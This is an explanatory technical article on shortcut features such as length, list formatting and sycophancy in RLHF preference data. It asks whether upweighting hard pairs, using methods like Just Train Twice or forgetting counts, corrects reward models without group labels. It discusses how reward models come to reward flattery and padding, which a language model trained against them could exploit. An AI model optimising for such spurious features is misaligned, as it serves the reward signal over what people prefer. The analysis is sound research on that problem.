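# Upweighting hard preference pairs when shortcut groups are unlabelled

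## What makes a preference pair hard, and how do shortcuts come into it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and record which they prefer. The prompt, the two responses and the recorded choice make up a preference pair. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many thousands of these pairs so that it can score any single response. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly, so it learns the wrong behaviour if the scores track something other than what people prefer.

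Reward models have a well-documented tendency to favour long answers. The longer answer is often better, so length predicts the labels fairly well, and a model that relies on it will be right on most pairs but wrong where the shorter answer is better. Several methods from image and text classification try to correct such faults without anyone having to identify the shortcut first. They find the training examples that a first model gets wrong and give them more weight in a second round of training. Whether this works on preference pairs depends on why the first model gets them wrong, which can happen for more than one reason.

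### The loss, and the weight it already gives

Most reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it by giving each item i a hidden strength p_i > 0. A judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, this probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) is the logistic function.

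Now let m be the margin of a pair: the score of the response that the label names as preferred, minus the score of the other. The reward model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(m), and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(m)

Ordinary training averages this loss over all pairs with equal weights. (The literature calls it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.)

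Pairs with equal weight in the average can still influence the model by different amounts. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − 1. By the chain rule, each pair therefore moves the parameters in the direction that raises its own margin, scaled by 1 − σ(m), which shrinks as the margin grows.

| Margin m | Probability of the recorded label, σ(m) | Loss, −log σ(m) | Gradient weight, 1 − σ(m) |
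|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

A pair that the model misranks by 2 points therefore gets e² (about 7.4) times the gradient weight of a pair that it ranks correctly by 2 points. Ordinary training already emphasises misranked pairs, and any method that upweights them adds to that emphasis.

That emphasis is limited because the weight can never exceed 1, and the weight is only one factor in the size of the update. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) wrote out the full gradient in *When Distance Distracts*. It is (σ(m) − 1) times the gradient of the score difference. The second factor shrinks when the model represents the two responses almost identically. A typical case is two code solutions that differ by a single logical error. The model may rank them the wrong way round and still get only a small correction. On RewardBench,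 a standard test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest average gradients of any category.

### Shortcuts in preference data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but doesn't make a response better. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, divide the features a model can read from a response into those that carry the qualities people want and spurious ones, such as verbosity or an agreeable tone. The true reward depends only on the wanted qualities. The two kinds of feature are correlated in the training data, so a model can lower its loss by using either, and the difference shows only on new data where that correlation no longer holds.

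In the length example, a pair is shortcut-aligned if the better response is the longer one and shortcut-conflicting if it is the shorter one. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a count by Singhal and colleagues in which annotators picked the longer answer in 56–63% of cases in publicly available collections of such pairs. That tilt is mild, but its effect on training is a problem.

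*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines five features of responses: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data behind several open reward models, the recorded preference went to the structured response in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response was structured. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. To see what reward models had learned from this, the team used a language model to rewrite responses, increasing one feature while keeping the rest of the content roughly the same. They then compared the reward models' choices between the two versions with the majority vote of three human judges. On these pairs, the five features correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with the human choices, so the models favoured features that people,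 if anything, mildly disliked.

The human judgements cover only 100 pairs per feature, and a rewrite that inflates one feature alone probably makes it more noticeable to judges than it would be in ordinary text, as Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest. The average also combines very different rates for different features. Reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the vagueness and jargon pairs but on only about 15% of the structure pairs, because the judges liked lists as well. So a feature can be a shortcut in some contexts and a fair sign of quality in others.

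Length can also be either a shortcut or a sign of real quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. With the chatbot's identity and other measured features held fixed, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and a one-standard-deviation increase in length with 8.3% higher odds. Zilinskas and colleagues do not call the length effect a bias, because a longer answer may simply be more complete. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares what people say they value with what they reward, length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature, although the survey did not ask about it. But in *SocialArena* (2026), a role-playing test in which outputs are short and annotators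 must justify every choice, the winner was longer in only 51.05% of comparisons.

The shortcut does not always favour the longer answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded correct answer. All five showed a length effect, but only the oldest rewarded padding. Several newer models, trained on data curated against verbosity, penalised padding enough to score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. For those models, the conflicting pairs are those in which the better answer is longer.

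Why does the built-in emphasis on misranked pairs not cure all this? The structure figure gives a worked case. Imagine a reward model that can detect nothing about a response except whether it contains a list, and that adds s points if it does. Among pairs where only one response is structured, 65.5% then have a margin of +s and 34.5% a margin of −s. Training settles where the two pulls cancel:

0.655 × (1 − σ(s)) = 0.345 × σ(s)

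The solution is σ(s) = 0.655, or s = 0.64. At that point, each pair that goes against the pattern has nearly twice the gradient weight of each pair that follows it (0.655 against 0.345), but nearly twice as many pairs follow it, so the two groups' gradients cancel while s is still positive. The gradient weight therefore stops the shortcut from growing but does not remove it. Counting each contrary pair 1.9 times would bring s down to zero, which is the basic idea of upweighting. A real reward model also uses the content, so its reliance on lists will depend on how much they add to what the content already predicts.

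### Four reasons why a pair can be hard

A hard pair is one that a given model misranks, fits late, forgets or fits with high loss, whatever the cause. Pairs in real data can be hard for at least four reasons, only one of which appears in the example above.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One response gives the right time in one sentence, and the other gives a wrong time in four paragraphs. The annotator correctly picks the short response, but a reward model that relies on length ranks the long one higher. This is a shortcut conflict, and upweighting the pair could plausibly correct the model's reliance on length.

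A pair can also be hard because its label is wrong. If the annotator misreads the question or clicks the wrong button, and so marks the worse response as preferred, a reward model that ranks the responses correctly will have a high loss on that pair because it disagrees with the label.

A third possibility is that the pair has no correct label. Suppose one reply is warm and chatty, the other is dry and exact, and two in three careful annotators would choose the chatty one. The best possible reward model then scores the chatty reply log 2, or about 0.69 points, higher, but one recorded label in three will still name the dry reply. Each of those labels has a negative margin and a loss of 1.10, even though the model cannot be improved. Such disputed pairs are not unusual. *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of votes on chatbots that search the web, describes the winning response as the one that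 suited the user rather than the correct one. In a check of 100 of its votes, experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, where guessing would give 50%.

Finally, a pair can be hard because its label takes skill to predict, even though the label is correct and any competent judge would agree with it. The code pair with one logical error is an example. The model may get it wrong without using a shortcut, because it isn't good enough to find the bug.

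These four pairs need different treatment. The pair with the shortcut conflict should get more weight. The mislabelled pair should get no weight or have its label corrected, and the disputed pair should end with a margin near zero however often it recurs. More weight on the buggy-code pair may help, or may only lead the model to memorise that one example. But if a model gives all four pairs a margin of −2, they have the same loss (2.13) and the same gradient weight (0.88). The loss depends only on the margin, so a rule based on one loss value must treat them alike.

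The causes of difficulty can also combine. With a reward model that scores purely by length, the reason a pair is hard depends on which response is better and which one the label prefers.

| Better response | Response named by the label | Loss of a model that scores by length |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | Longer (correct label) | Low |
| Longer | Shorter (wrong label) | High |
| Shorter | Shorter (correct label) | High |
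| Shorter | Longer (wrong label) | Low |

The pairs this model gets wrong are a mix of conflicting pairs with correct labels and aligned pairs with wrong labels. Only the correctly labelled conflicting pairs are worth upweighting. Conflicting pairs with wrong labels go unnoticed because their loss is low, and they are likely to be common, since a hurried annotator may also favour the longer response.

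The blend also appears in evaluation. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 1,000 pairs from a public chatbot arena. In each pair, one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted, but the human vote went to the shorter one. Five reward models matched the vote on between 20% and 51% of these pairs. This is strong evidence that the models rely on style, but weaker evidence of how often they are wrong, because the pairs were selected by vote and nobody checked which response was better. Some votes will be mistakes or matters of taste, and a perfect reward model would be marked wrong on the mistakes.

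### Groups, and what becomes of them in pairs

Research on shortcuts in classification measures the damage by group. Imagine a classifier that must tell cows from camels in photographs, where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Crossing the label with the background gives four groups. A classifier that goes by the background does very well on cows on grass and camels on sand, and badly on the two rare combinations. Its average accuracy looks fine. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest:

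worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over groups g, of the share of examples in g that the model gets right

If every photograph is labelled with its background, training can optimize this number directly. Ye and colleagues describe methods that need these labels to enforce consistent performance across groups.

The same recipe on preference pairs would cross the label ("A won" or "B won") with the attribute ("A is longer" or "B is longer"), again giving four groups. But which response carries the letter A is arbitrary. Swap the two responses, and a pair from the group "A won, A is longer" becomes one from "B won, B is longer", with the same text and the same preference. A reward model scores each response separately, so the swap leaves the margin, the loss and the gradient exactly as they were. The four groups collapse into two: pairs whose label goes with length and pairs whose label goes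 against it. With correct labels these are the aligned and the conflicting pairs. (Pairs of equal length form a neutral remainder.)

Preference pairs have no meaningful rare class either. A file that always stores the chosen response first has 100% of its labels in one class, and the same file after shuffling has about 50%, but a reward model trains on identical losses in both cases. In the Compar:IA votes that Zilinskas and colleagues studied, model A won 49.9% of the time. In classification, some methods for hidden groups get part of their effect from balancing uneven classes, and preference pairs have no such classes to balance. They do have an imbalance between aligned and conflicting pairs, but it is modest on the counts above. For length and structure, roughly 35–45% of labels go against the feature, a much larger share than the handful of cows on sand.

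Worst-group accuracy is still informative after the collapse. If 60% of pairs are aligned, a model that always picks the longer response has an average accuracy of 60% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, can measure the groups separately because it has three versions of every correct and every incorrect response: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives comparisons in which style favours the correct answer, favours the incorrect one, or is equal. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a widely used preference dataset. Its accuracy was 66.9% overall, 87.6% where style favoured the correct answer, and 70.6% where style was equal. Where style favoured the incorrect answer, accuracy was 42.4%, which is worse than chance. The benchmark fixes which answer is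 correct in advance, so the 42.4% is a cleaner measure of harm than a score against votes.

All of this assumes that someone knows which feature to split on. Length is easy because a computer can count words, but nobody has a complete list of the other shortcuts. While testing for known faults, Fein and colleagues found two new ones, sensitivity to answer order and a bias for or against the writing style of particular language models. Automated search helps up to a point. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for discovering shortcuts in text data, found length and formatting cues in the benchmark RewardBench 2 without being told to look for them. On one of the six subsets, it tested 95 candidate features and kept none. That subset may have no shortcut cues, or it may have cues that the search cannot express.

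Listing more shortcuts would not solve the problem either. Each added shortcut doubles the number of groups, because a pair can be aligned on one feature and conflicting on another, so the five features of Bharadwaj and colleagues already give 32 groups. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised length while training a language model and got shorter answers that were more overconfident and less accurate on open questions. They argue that spurious features are partly informative about quality and correlated with one another, and that preference data alone cannot fully determine which features are spurious. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that, under certain assumptions, one can recover the features that matter from the differences between annotators, provided that no spurious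 feature sways all of them. If one did, the data would not distinguish it from a real reason for the preference.

Even when the shortcut is length, a word count isn't enough to assign a pair to a group. It shows which response is longer, but whether the pair is aligned or conflicting also depends on which response is better. The dataset's only evidence of that is the recorded label, which may be wrong.

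## How does training a model twice turn its first errors into extra weight?

Sorting preference pairs into aligned and conflicting groups requires knowing the shortcut and which response is better. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for the same problem in classification, known as JTT, that needs no group labels on the training data. A model that trains only briefly tends to learn the easy shortcut first, so the training examples it still gets wrong are likely to be the ones where the shortcut fails. A second model can then train on extra copies of those examples.

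### The procedure, for photographs and for pairs

Waterbirds, the dataset on which Liu and colleagues did most of their analysis, serves as an example. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, and the classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so the background is a shortcut. JTT has four steps:

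1. Train a first-pass model on all the images with ordinary training, and stop after T steps. On Waterbirds, T was 60 passes through the data.
2. Run this model on the same training images and collect the ones it misclassifies. These form the error set, E.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each image in E and one copy of every other image. On Waterbirds, λ was 100.
4. Train a final model on the new set with ordinary training, for longer than the first.

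The final model therefore minimises

λ × (sum of losses over E) + (sum of losses over all other examples)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary training. The error set stays fixed during the second run, which worked better on Waterbirds than refreshing it every 10 or 20 passes. Liu and colleagues chose T and λ by trying several values and keeping those with the best worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels.

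For preference pairs, "misranked" takes the place of "misclassified". Let m₁(i) be the margin that the first-pass model gives to pair i, and m(i) the margin under the final model as it trains. Then

E = all pairs i with m₁(i) < 0

loss = λ × Σ (i in E) −log σ(m(i)) + Σ (i not in E) −log σ(m(i))

The gradient weight of a pair in the error set rises from 1 − σ(m) to λ(1 − σ(m)). In ordinary training, that weight can't exceed 1, and it shrinks as the model learns the pair. With λ = 6, a pair in the error set still has a weight of 0.72 when the final model ranks it correctly with a margin of 2. A pair outside the error set would need a margin of about −0.9 to have the same weight. The extra weight therefore depends on which pairs the first model got wrong, whether or not the final model has since learned them.

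A large λ can also overshoot. Take the imaginary reward model from the previous section that sees only whether a response contains a list, on data where 65.5% of labels favour the list. Its error set is the other 34.5% of pairs. The second run settles where

0.655 × (1 − σ(s)) = λ × 0.345 × σ(s), which gives s = log(0.655 / 0.345λ)

The bonus for a list is 0.64 points at λ = 1 and zero at λ = 1.9. At λ = 6 it is −1.15, so the model penalises lists. Liu and colleagues chose λ = 6 for text and 50 and 100 for images, but the groups they wanted to help made up only about 1% of the data. Where 35–45% of pairs conflict with the shortcut, the same calculation gives a λ between 1.2 and 1.9.

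### Why the first model has to be weak

A large network trained for long enough can fit every training example by memorising the ones that the shortcut gets wrong. Its error set is then empty, so there is nothing to upweight. Stopping after T steps can prevent this, as can penalising large parameter values. On Waterbirds, JTT worked best with a penalty 10,000 times as strong as the one that suited ordinary training.

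The first model can also be too weak. When Liu and colleagues varied T between 20 and 100 passes on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high from 40 to 60 and fell on either side. A model that has barely begun to learn presumably makes mistakes of every kind, so we can learn little about the shortcut from its errors. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) count the careful tuning of this first phase among JTT's main drawbacks.

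The method also relies on the model learning the shortcut before the real feature. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) contains a proof that, in a simplified setting, gradient descent learns the shortcut very quickly while hardly learning the real feature. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for this. Let α be the share of training examples that are shortcut-aligned, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and of the real ("core") feature as signals for learning. Suppose that

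β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

Then there is a period at the start of training when aligned examples have a positive expected margin and a loss below log 2, the loss at a margin of zero, while conflicting examples have a negative expected margin and a loss above log 2. If training stopped during this period, the model would, on average, misclassify only the conflicting examples.

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of aligned examples minus the share of conflicting ones, which is how much of the shortcut's pull remains after the two partly cancel. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the same factor from a different mathematical model. On Waterbirds, α is 0.95 and the factor is 0.9, so the shortcut need only be about 1.1 times as strong as the real feature. In preference data, length and list structure agree with roughly 55–65% of labels, so the factor is between 0.1 and 0.3 and the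 shortcut would have to be about 3 to 10 times as strong. Both proofs are about idealised classifiers, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a reward model may never go through a phase in which most of its errors are on examples that conflict with the shortcut.

Qiu and colleagues also tested what happens when the shortcut is not much simpler than the real feature. They generated strings of +1s and −1s in which one set of positions determined the label by a fixed rule, and another set determined a shortcut by a simpler rule. They then measured the overlap between an early-stopped model's errors and the true set of conflicting examples, as the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. When the shortcut was far easier to learn, JTT found the conflicting examples well. When the network learned both rules gradually and at the same time, the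 overlap stayed below 0.5 and upweighting did not improve worst-group accuracy. They got the same result on an image dataset designed to be difficult. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks overstate how well these methods work, because the shortcuts in those benchmarks are much simpler than the real features.

Length is a very simple feature, which helps JTT on preference pairs. Sycophancy and vagueness are harder to recognise, and a reward model may well learn them while it learns to judge content.

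### What JTT gained, and what it cost

Liu and colleagues tested JTT on Waterbirds and three larger datasets. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to classify each person as blond or not, and gender is a shortcut because very few of the men are blond. MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The task is to determine whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are a shortcut to "contradiction". CivilComments contains online comments to classify as toxic or not, and mentions of particular religions, races, genders or sexual orientations correlate with toxicity.

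The comparison with group-labelled training used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which requires a group label for every training example and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
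| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and closed three-quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. The gain ranged from 4.7 points on MultiNLI to 33.9 on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points overall and by 7.6 on CelebA. On the first three datasets, group DRO had higher worst-group and average accuracy than JTT, so part of JTT's drop in average accuracy came from training without group labels.

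### What the error set contains

The training data in these benchmarks has group labels, which JTT does not use. Liu and colleagues used them afterwards to see which examples the first-pass model had picked out. The worst group is the one with the lowest test accuracy under ordinary training. Recall is the share of that group in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set from that group. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

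| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Recall | Precision | Size of error set, as a share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | about 5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | about 11% |

The first-pass model's error set contains most of the worst group, but also many other examples. Its precision is low partly because a group that makes up 1% of the data can't fill a large error set. The worst group is still 16 times as common in the error set as in the data on Waterbirds, but only 2.2 times as common on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, the first-pass model got about 30% of the training examples wrong, and nearly 98% of the extra weight went to examples outside the worst group. Many of these were probably difficult sentences. *Outlier-Aware Training for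 Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022), which deals with shortcuts based on negation words, reports similar or better worst-group accuracy after removing outliers from the error set before upweighting it.

The CivilComments error set doesn't fit the shortcut explanation. A model that treated mentions of religion or race as signs of toxicity would wrongly flag harmless comments containing them, yet such comments were less than a tenth as common in the error set as in the training data. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set, whichever identity they mentioned. According to the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), toxic comments make up 11.3% of the data, so an error set containing every toxic comment and only toxic comments would show a ratio of 8.8. It seems that the first-pass model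 had learned to label nearly every comment harmless, and that JTT then upweighted the rare toxic class.

Something similar happened on Waterbirds, where only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. The table below combines the ratios from Liu and colleagues with the group counts from Idrissi and colleagues. The Idrissi table has the two bird labels the wrong way round. The figures for the error set and the second run are approximate.

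| Group | Share of original training set | Images in error set | Share of second training set (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (conflicting) | 1.2% | 49 of 56 | 16% |
| Landbirds on water (conflicting) | 3.8% | 69 of 184 | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water (aligned) | 22.0% | 136 of 1,057 | 48% |
| Landbirds on land (aligned) | 73.0% | 3 of 3,498 | 13% |

In over half of the error set's images, the background matches the bird. Upweighting the error set raises the share of conflicting images in the training set from 5% to 39%, but it also raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 64%. JTT thus corrects for both the background and the rarity of waterbirds.

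Experiments by Liu and colleagues help to separate the two effects. Removing all waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, even though these images agree with the shortcut. Some of that loss may be due to a poor setting of λ, which they kept at the value that suited the full error set. They also used the true group labels to upweight only the images that conflict with the shortcut, which is what JTT is meant to approximate. Worst-group accuracy was then 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%. So on these two datasets, a perfect detector of shortcut conflicts would have done worse than JTT's impure error set.

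In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%. The replacements came from the whole group, including images that the first-pass model had classified correctly, so the number of images from each group mattered much more than whether an individual image had been difficult. Worst-group accuracy dropped significantly when they instead replaced the aligned images in the error set with random aligned images without regard to class, most of which would have been landbirds on land.

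This test used only one small dataset. If the result holds for preference pairs, a first-pass model's error is useful only as a clue to a pair's group, and errors with another cause, such as a wrong label, are not useful. A method would then not have to find especially instructive pairs, or all the conflicting ones, as long as it got the proportions right.

### Why pairs offer no rare class to rescue

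A classifier that sees waterbirds in only 23% of its training images learns to predict "landbird" for ambiguous images. Upweighting waterbirds on any background counteracts this bias, and the removal experiment suggests that a good part of JTT's gain came from that correction.

A reward model has no such default answer to correct. The order of the two responses is arbitrary and doesn't affect the margin, so preference pairs have no rare class to upweight. Only the part of JTT's gain that comes from countering the shortcut could carry over to reward models.

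These experiments don't show how large that part is. Upweighting only the conflicting images improved on ordinary training by 3.3 points on Waterbirds and 10.0 on CelebA, but class imbalance was still hurting those models' performance, so the figures may be too low. JTT gained 4.7 points on MultiNLI, which is probably the closest of the four datasets to preference data because it consists of text and each of its three classes makes up a third of the examples.

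### When JTT helps, according to later tests

Even that gain disappeared when Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison. They tested 50 random combinations of settings for every method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. Ordinary training's worst-group accuracy was much higher than in the original paper, at 85.5% on Waterbirds (up from 72.6%) and 79.7% on CelebA (up from 47.2%). JTT got 85.6% on Waterbirds and 75.6% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, JTT got 67.5% and ordinary training got 67.6%.

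JTT clearly beat ordinary training only on CivilComments, by 67.8% to 61.3%. Idrissi and colleagues also tried sampling each class equally often, which needs neither a first-pass model nor a λ. This scored 67.5% on CivilComments and averaged 76.2% over the four datasets, against 74.1% for JTT and 73.5% for ordinary training. The similar scores on CivilComments are what one would expect if JTT's error set was roughly the set of toxic comments.

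*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In the hardest test, Yang and colleagues had no group labels even for choosing the training settings, so they picked models by accuracy on the worst class. JTT averaged 60.1% worst-group accuracy and ordinary training 59.9%, but JTT's effect varied widely between datasets. On the chest X-rays of the CheXpert dataset, where the classes are uneven, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 60.4%, although simply resampling the classes reached 74.3%. JTT lowered worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 48.3% on CelebA and from 63.2% to 51.0% on CivilComments. Across all the algorithms, Yang and colleagues found consistent gains on datasets with strong shortcuts or uneven classes, but little or none elsewhere.

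There is some evidence that JTT can do more than balance classes. Fazla and Hashemi report results on coloured handwritten digits, where 99.5% of the training images are shortcut-aligned. Ordinary training with balanced classes reached a worst-group accuracy of 56.6%, compared with 74.0% for JTT, a figure they took from earlier work. The results come from different experiments, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but class balance can't easily explain the gap. Here α is 0.995, so the factor 2α − 1 is 0.99, and early errors should identify the conflicting images about as well as they ever will.

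On MultiNLI, by contrast, negation words appear in only about 7% of the examples, so a model has to learn other features from the start. Idrissi and colleagues call this a mild shortcut. Group DRO still reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% in their tests, more than 10 points above ordinary training, so there was a fault that could be corrected from the data. JTT's first-pass errors did not identify the right examples. Shortcuts in preference data are mild in a different way, since length differs in almost every pair but the longer response is preferred only slightly more often than not. A first-pass reward model would likewise have to learn a good deal about content to reduce its loss, and many of its remaining errors would then have little to do with length.

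## Which other signals can pick out hard pairs?

JTT selects training examples only by whether the first-pass model got them right. Other methods from image and text classification use more information. Some track whether the model learns an example and later forgets it. Some rank each example's loss against all the others at every step, and some compare the losses of two models, one of which is deliberately trained to rely on the shortcut.

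### Examples that a model learns and then forgets

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, say that an example undergoes a forgetting event when the model classifies it correctly at one point in training and wrongly at the next. For a preference pair i, the equivalent is a margin that changes from positive to negative:

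m_i(t) > 0 and m_i(t + 1) < 0

Checking every example after every update would take too much compute, so Toneva and colleagues checked each one only when it came up in training. Their counts are therefore lower bounds.

Toneva and colleagues did much of their analysis on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In all five of their runs, the network learned the same 31.3% of the images and never forgot them. Removing about 30% of the training images, starting with the least forgotten, left accuracy on new images about the same. The most forgotten images tended to have unusual features. When the researchers changed 20% of the labels at random, the images with changed labels became the most forgotten, and none of them was among the never-forgotten images. A forgotten example may therefore be an informative exception or a labelling mistake, like an example in JTT's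 error set.

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, used forgetting to counter shortcuts in text. They call an example forgettable if the model forgets it at least once or never gets it right. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a small model on all the data for five passes, and record after each pass which examples it gets right.
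2. Collect the forgettable examples.
3. Train BERT, a much larger pretrained language model, on all the data for three passes.
4. Train BERT for three more passes on the forgettable examples only, with smaller updates.

The small model was either a bag-of-words model, which averages each sentence's word vectors and ignores their order, or a small network that reads the words in sequence. With the bag-of-words model, 63,390 of the 392,703 sentence pairs in the full MultiNLI training set (16%) were forgettable.

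The main shortcut here is word overlap. Two sentences that share most of their words usually agree in meaning, but "The president advised the doctor" does not imply "The doctor advised the president". The HANS test set contains only high-overlap pairs, so a model that relies on overlap can only guess. PAWS tests the same shortcut on pairs of questions that may be paraphrases, and FEVER-Symmetric tests a different shortcut in fact-checking. The table gives BERT's accuracy before and after the extra training on the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples.

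| Training data | Ordinary test | Test where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.4% → 83.1% | HANS: 62.9% → 70.5% |
| Quora question pairs | 90.9% → 89.0% | PAWS: 34.5% → 48.8% |
| FEVER | 86.1% → 87.1% | FEVER-Symmetric, first version: 57.7% → 61.0% |

More training alone doesn't explain the gain on HANS, because three extra passes on 63,390 random examples gave only 63.6%. The PAWS figure is less certain because that test has 677 question pairs and the result varied by about 5 points between runs.

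Extra training on the forgettable examples may have helped because negation barely predicts the label in them. In the full MultiNLI data, 31.5% of contradictions contain a negation word, compared with 10.4% of other examples. Among the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%. Forgettable examples also gave better results on both MultiNLI and HANS than the examples with the highest loss at the end of training, so an example's training history seems to provide information that its final loss doesn't.

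Forgettable examples alone can't replace the full dataset. BERT scored 68.2% on MultiNLI when trained on only the 63,390 forgettable examples, compared with 79.9% when trained on the same number of random examples. It apparently has to learn the task from ordinary examples before the hard ones help much.

The choice of small model also determines which shortcut the method corrects. Using forgettable examples from the bag-of-words model brought no improvement on a version of MultiNLI that is hard to solve from the second sentence alone. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used forgettable examples from a small model given only the second sentence, accuracy on that test rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. A bag-of-words reward model that averages word vectors has no direct information about length, because averaging removes the number of words, so its errors might not reveal a length shortcut.

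### Forgetting when each pair comes up once

Many developers train reward models for a single pass through the data, so the model never revisits a pair in training, when forgetting could be observed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports using one pass for the reward model because more passes quickly led to overfitting. *RLBFF* (2025) also uses one pass to avoid overfitting, and *Command A* (2025) reports that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data.

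Not every project trains for only one pass. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists several that got strong results with two or more. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) reports using two passes when training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and one when it adjusted all the model's parameters. But two passes allow at most one observed forgetting event per pair. On CIFAR-10, Toneva and colleagues needed about 25 passes for a reasonable ranking of examples, and the ranking became very stable only after 75.

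If training visits each pair only once, "forgettable" just means "misranked on that visit", which would apply to a large share of the data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained ordinary reward models on three preference datasets and measured accuracies of 61.5%, 70% and 80% on pairs kept out of training. During a single pass, every pair is new to the model, so we would expect it to misrank at least 20–40% of them. It would also misrank more of the early pairs than the late ones because it had learned less by then, so whether a pair counted as hard would depend partly on its place in the shuffled data.

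A developer could avoid this by saving the model at several points during the pass and scoring the same pairs with each saved copy. Suppose the model trains on a pair once, at step 300 of 1,000, and the pair's margin is +0.6 at step 400, −0.2 at step 700 and +0.3 at step 1,000. The model has forgotten the pair once and then learned it again. This method requires more scoring but no more training.

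Counting sign changes would make an evenly disputed preference pair appear highly forgettable, though, because small fluctuations will keep pushing its margin across zero. Measuring the size of the change helps, since a small fluctuation is unlikely to explain a fall from +2 to −1. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) measures the size of changes under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It tracks each pair's margin, relative to a fixed starting model, across successive stages of training. It then compares the quarter of pairs with the lowest margins to the quarter with the highest, to see whether hard or easy pairs account for an overall change.

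### Training on the worst losses at every step

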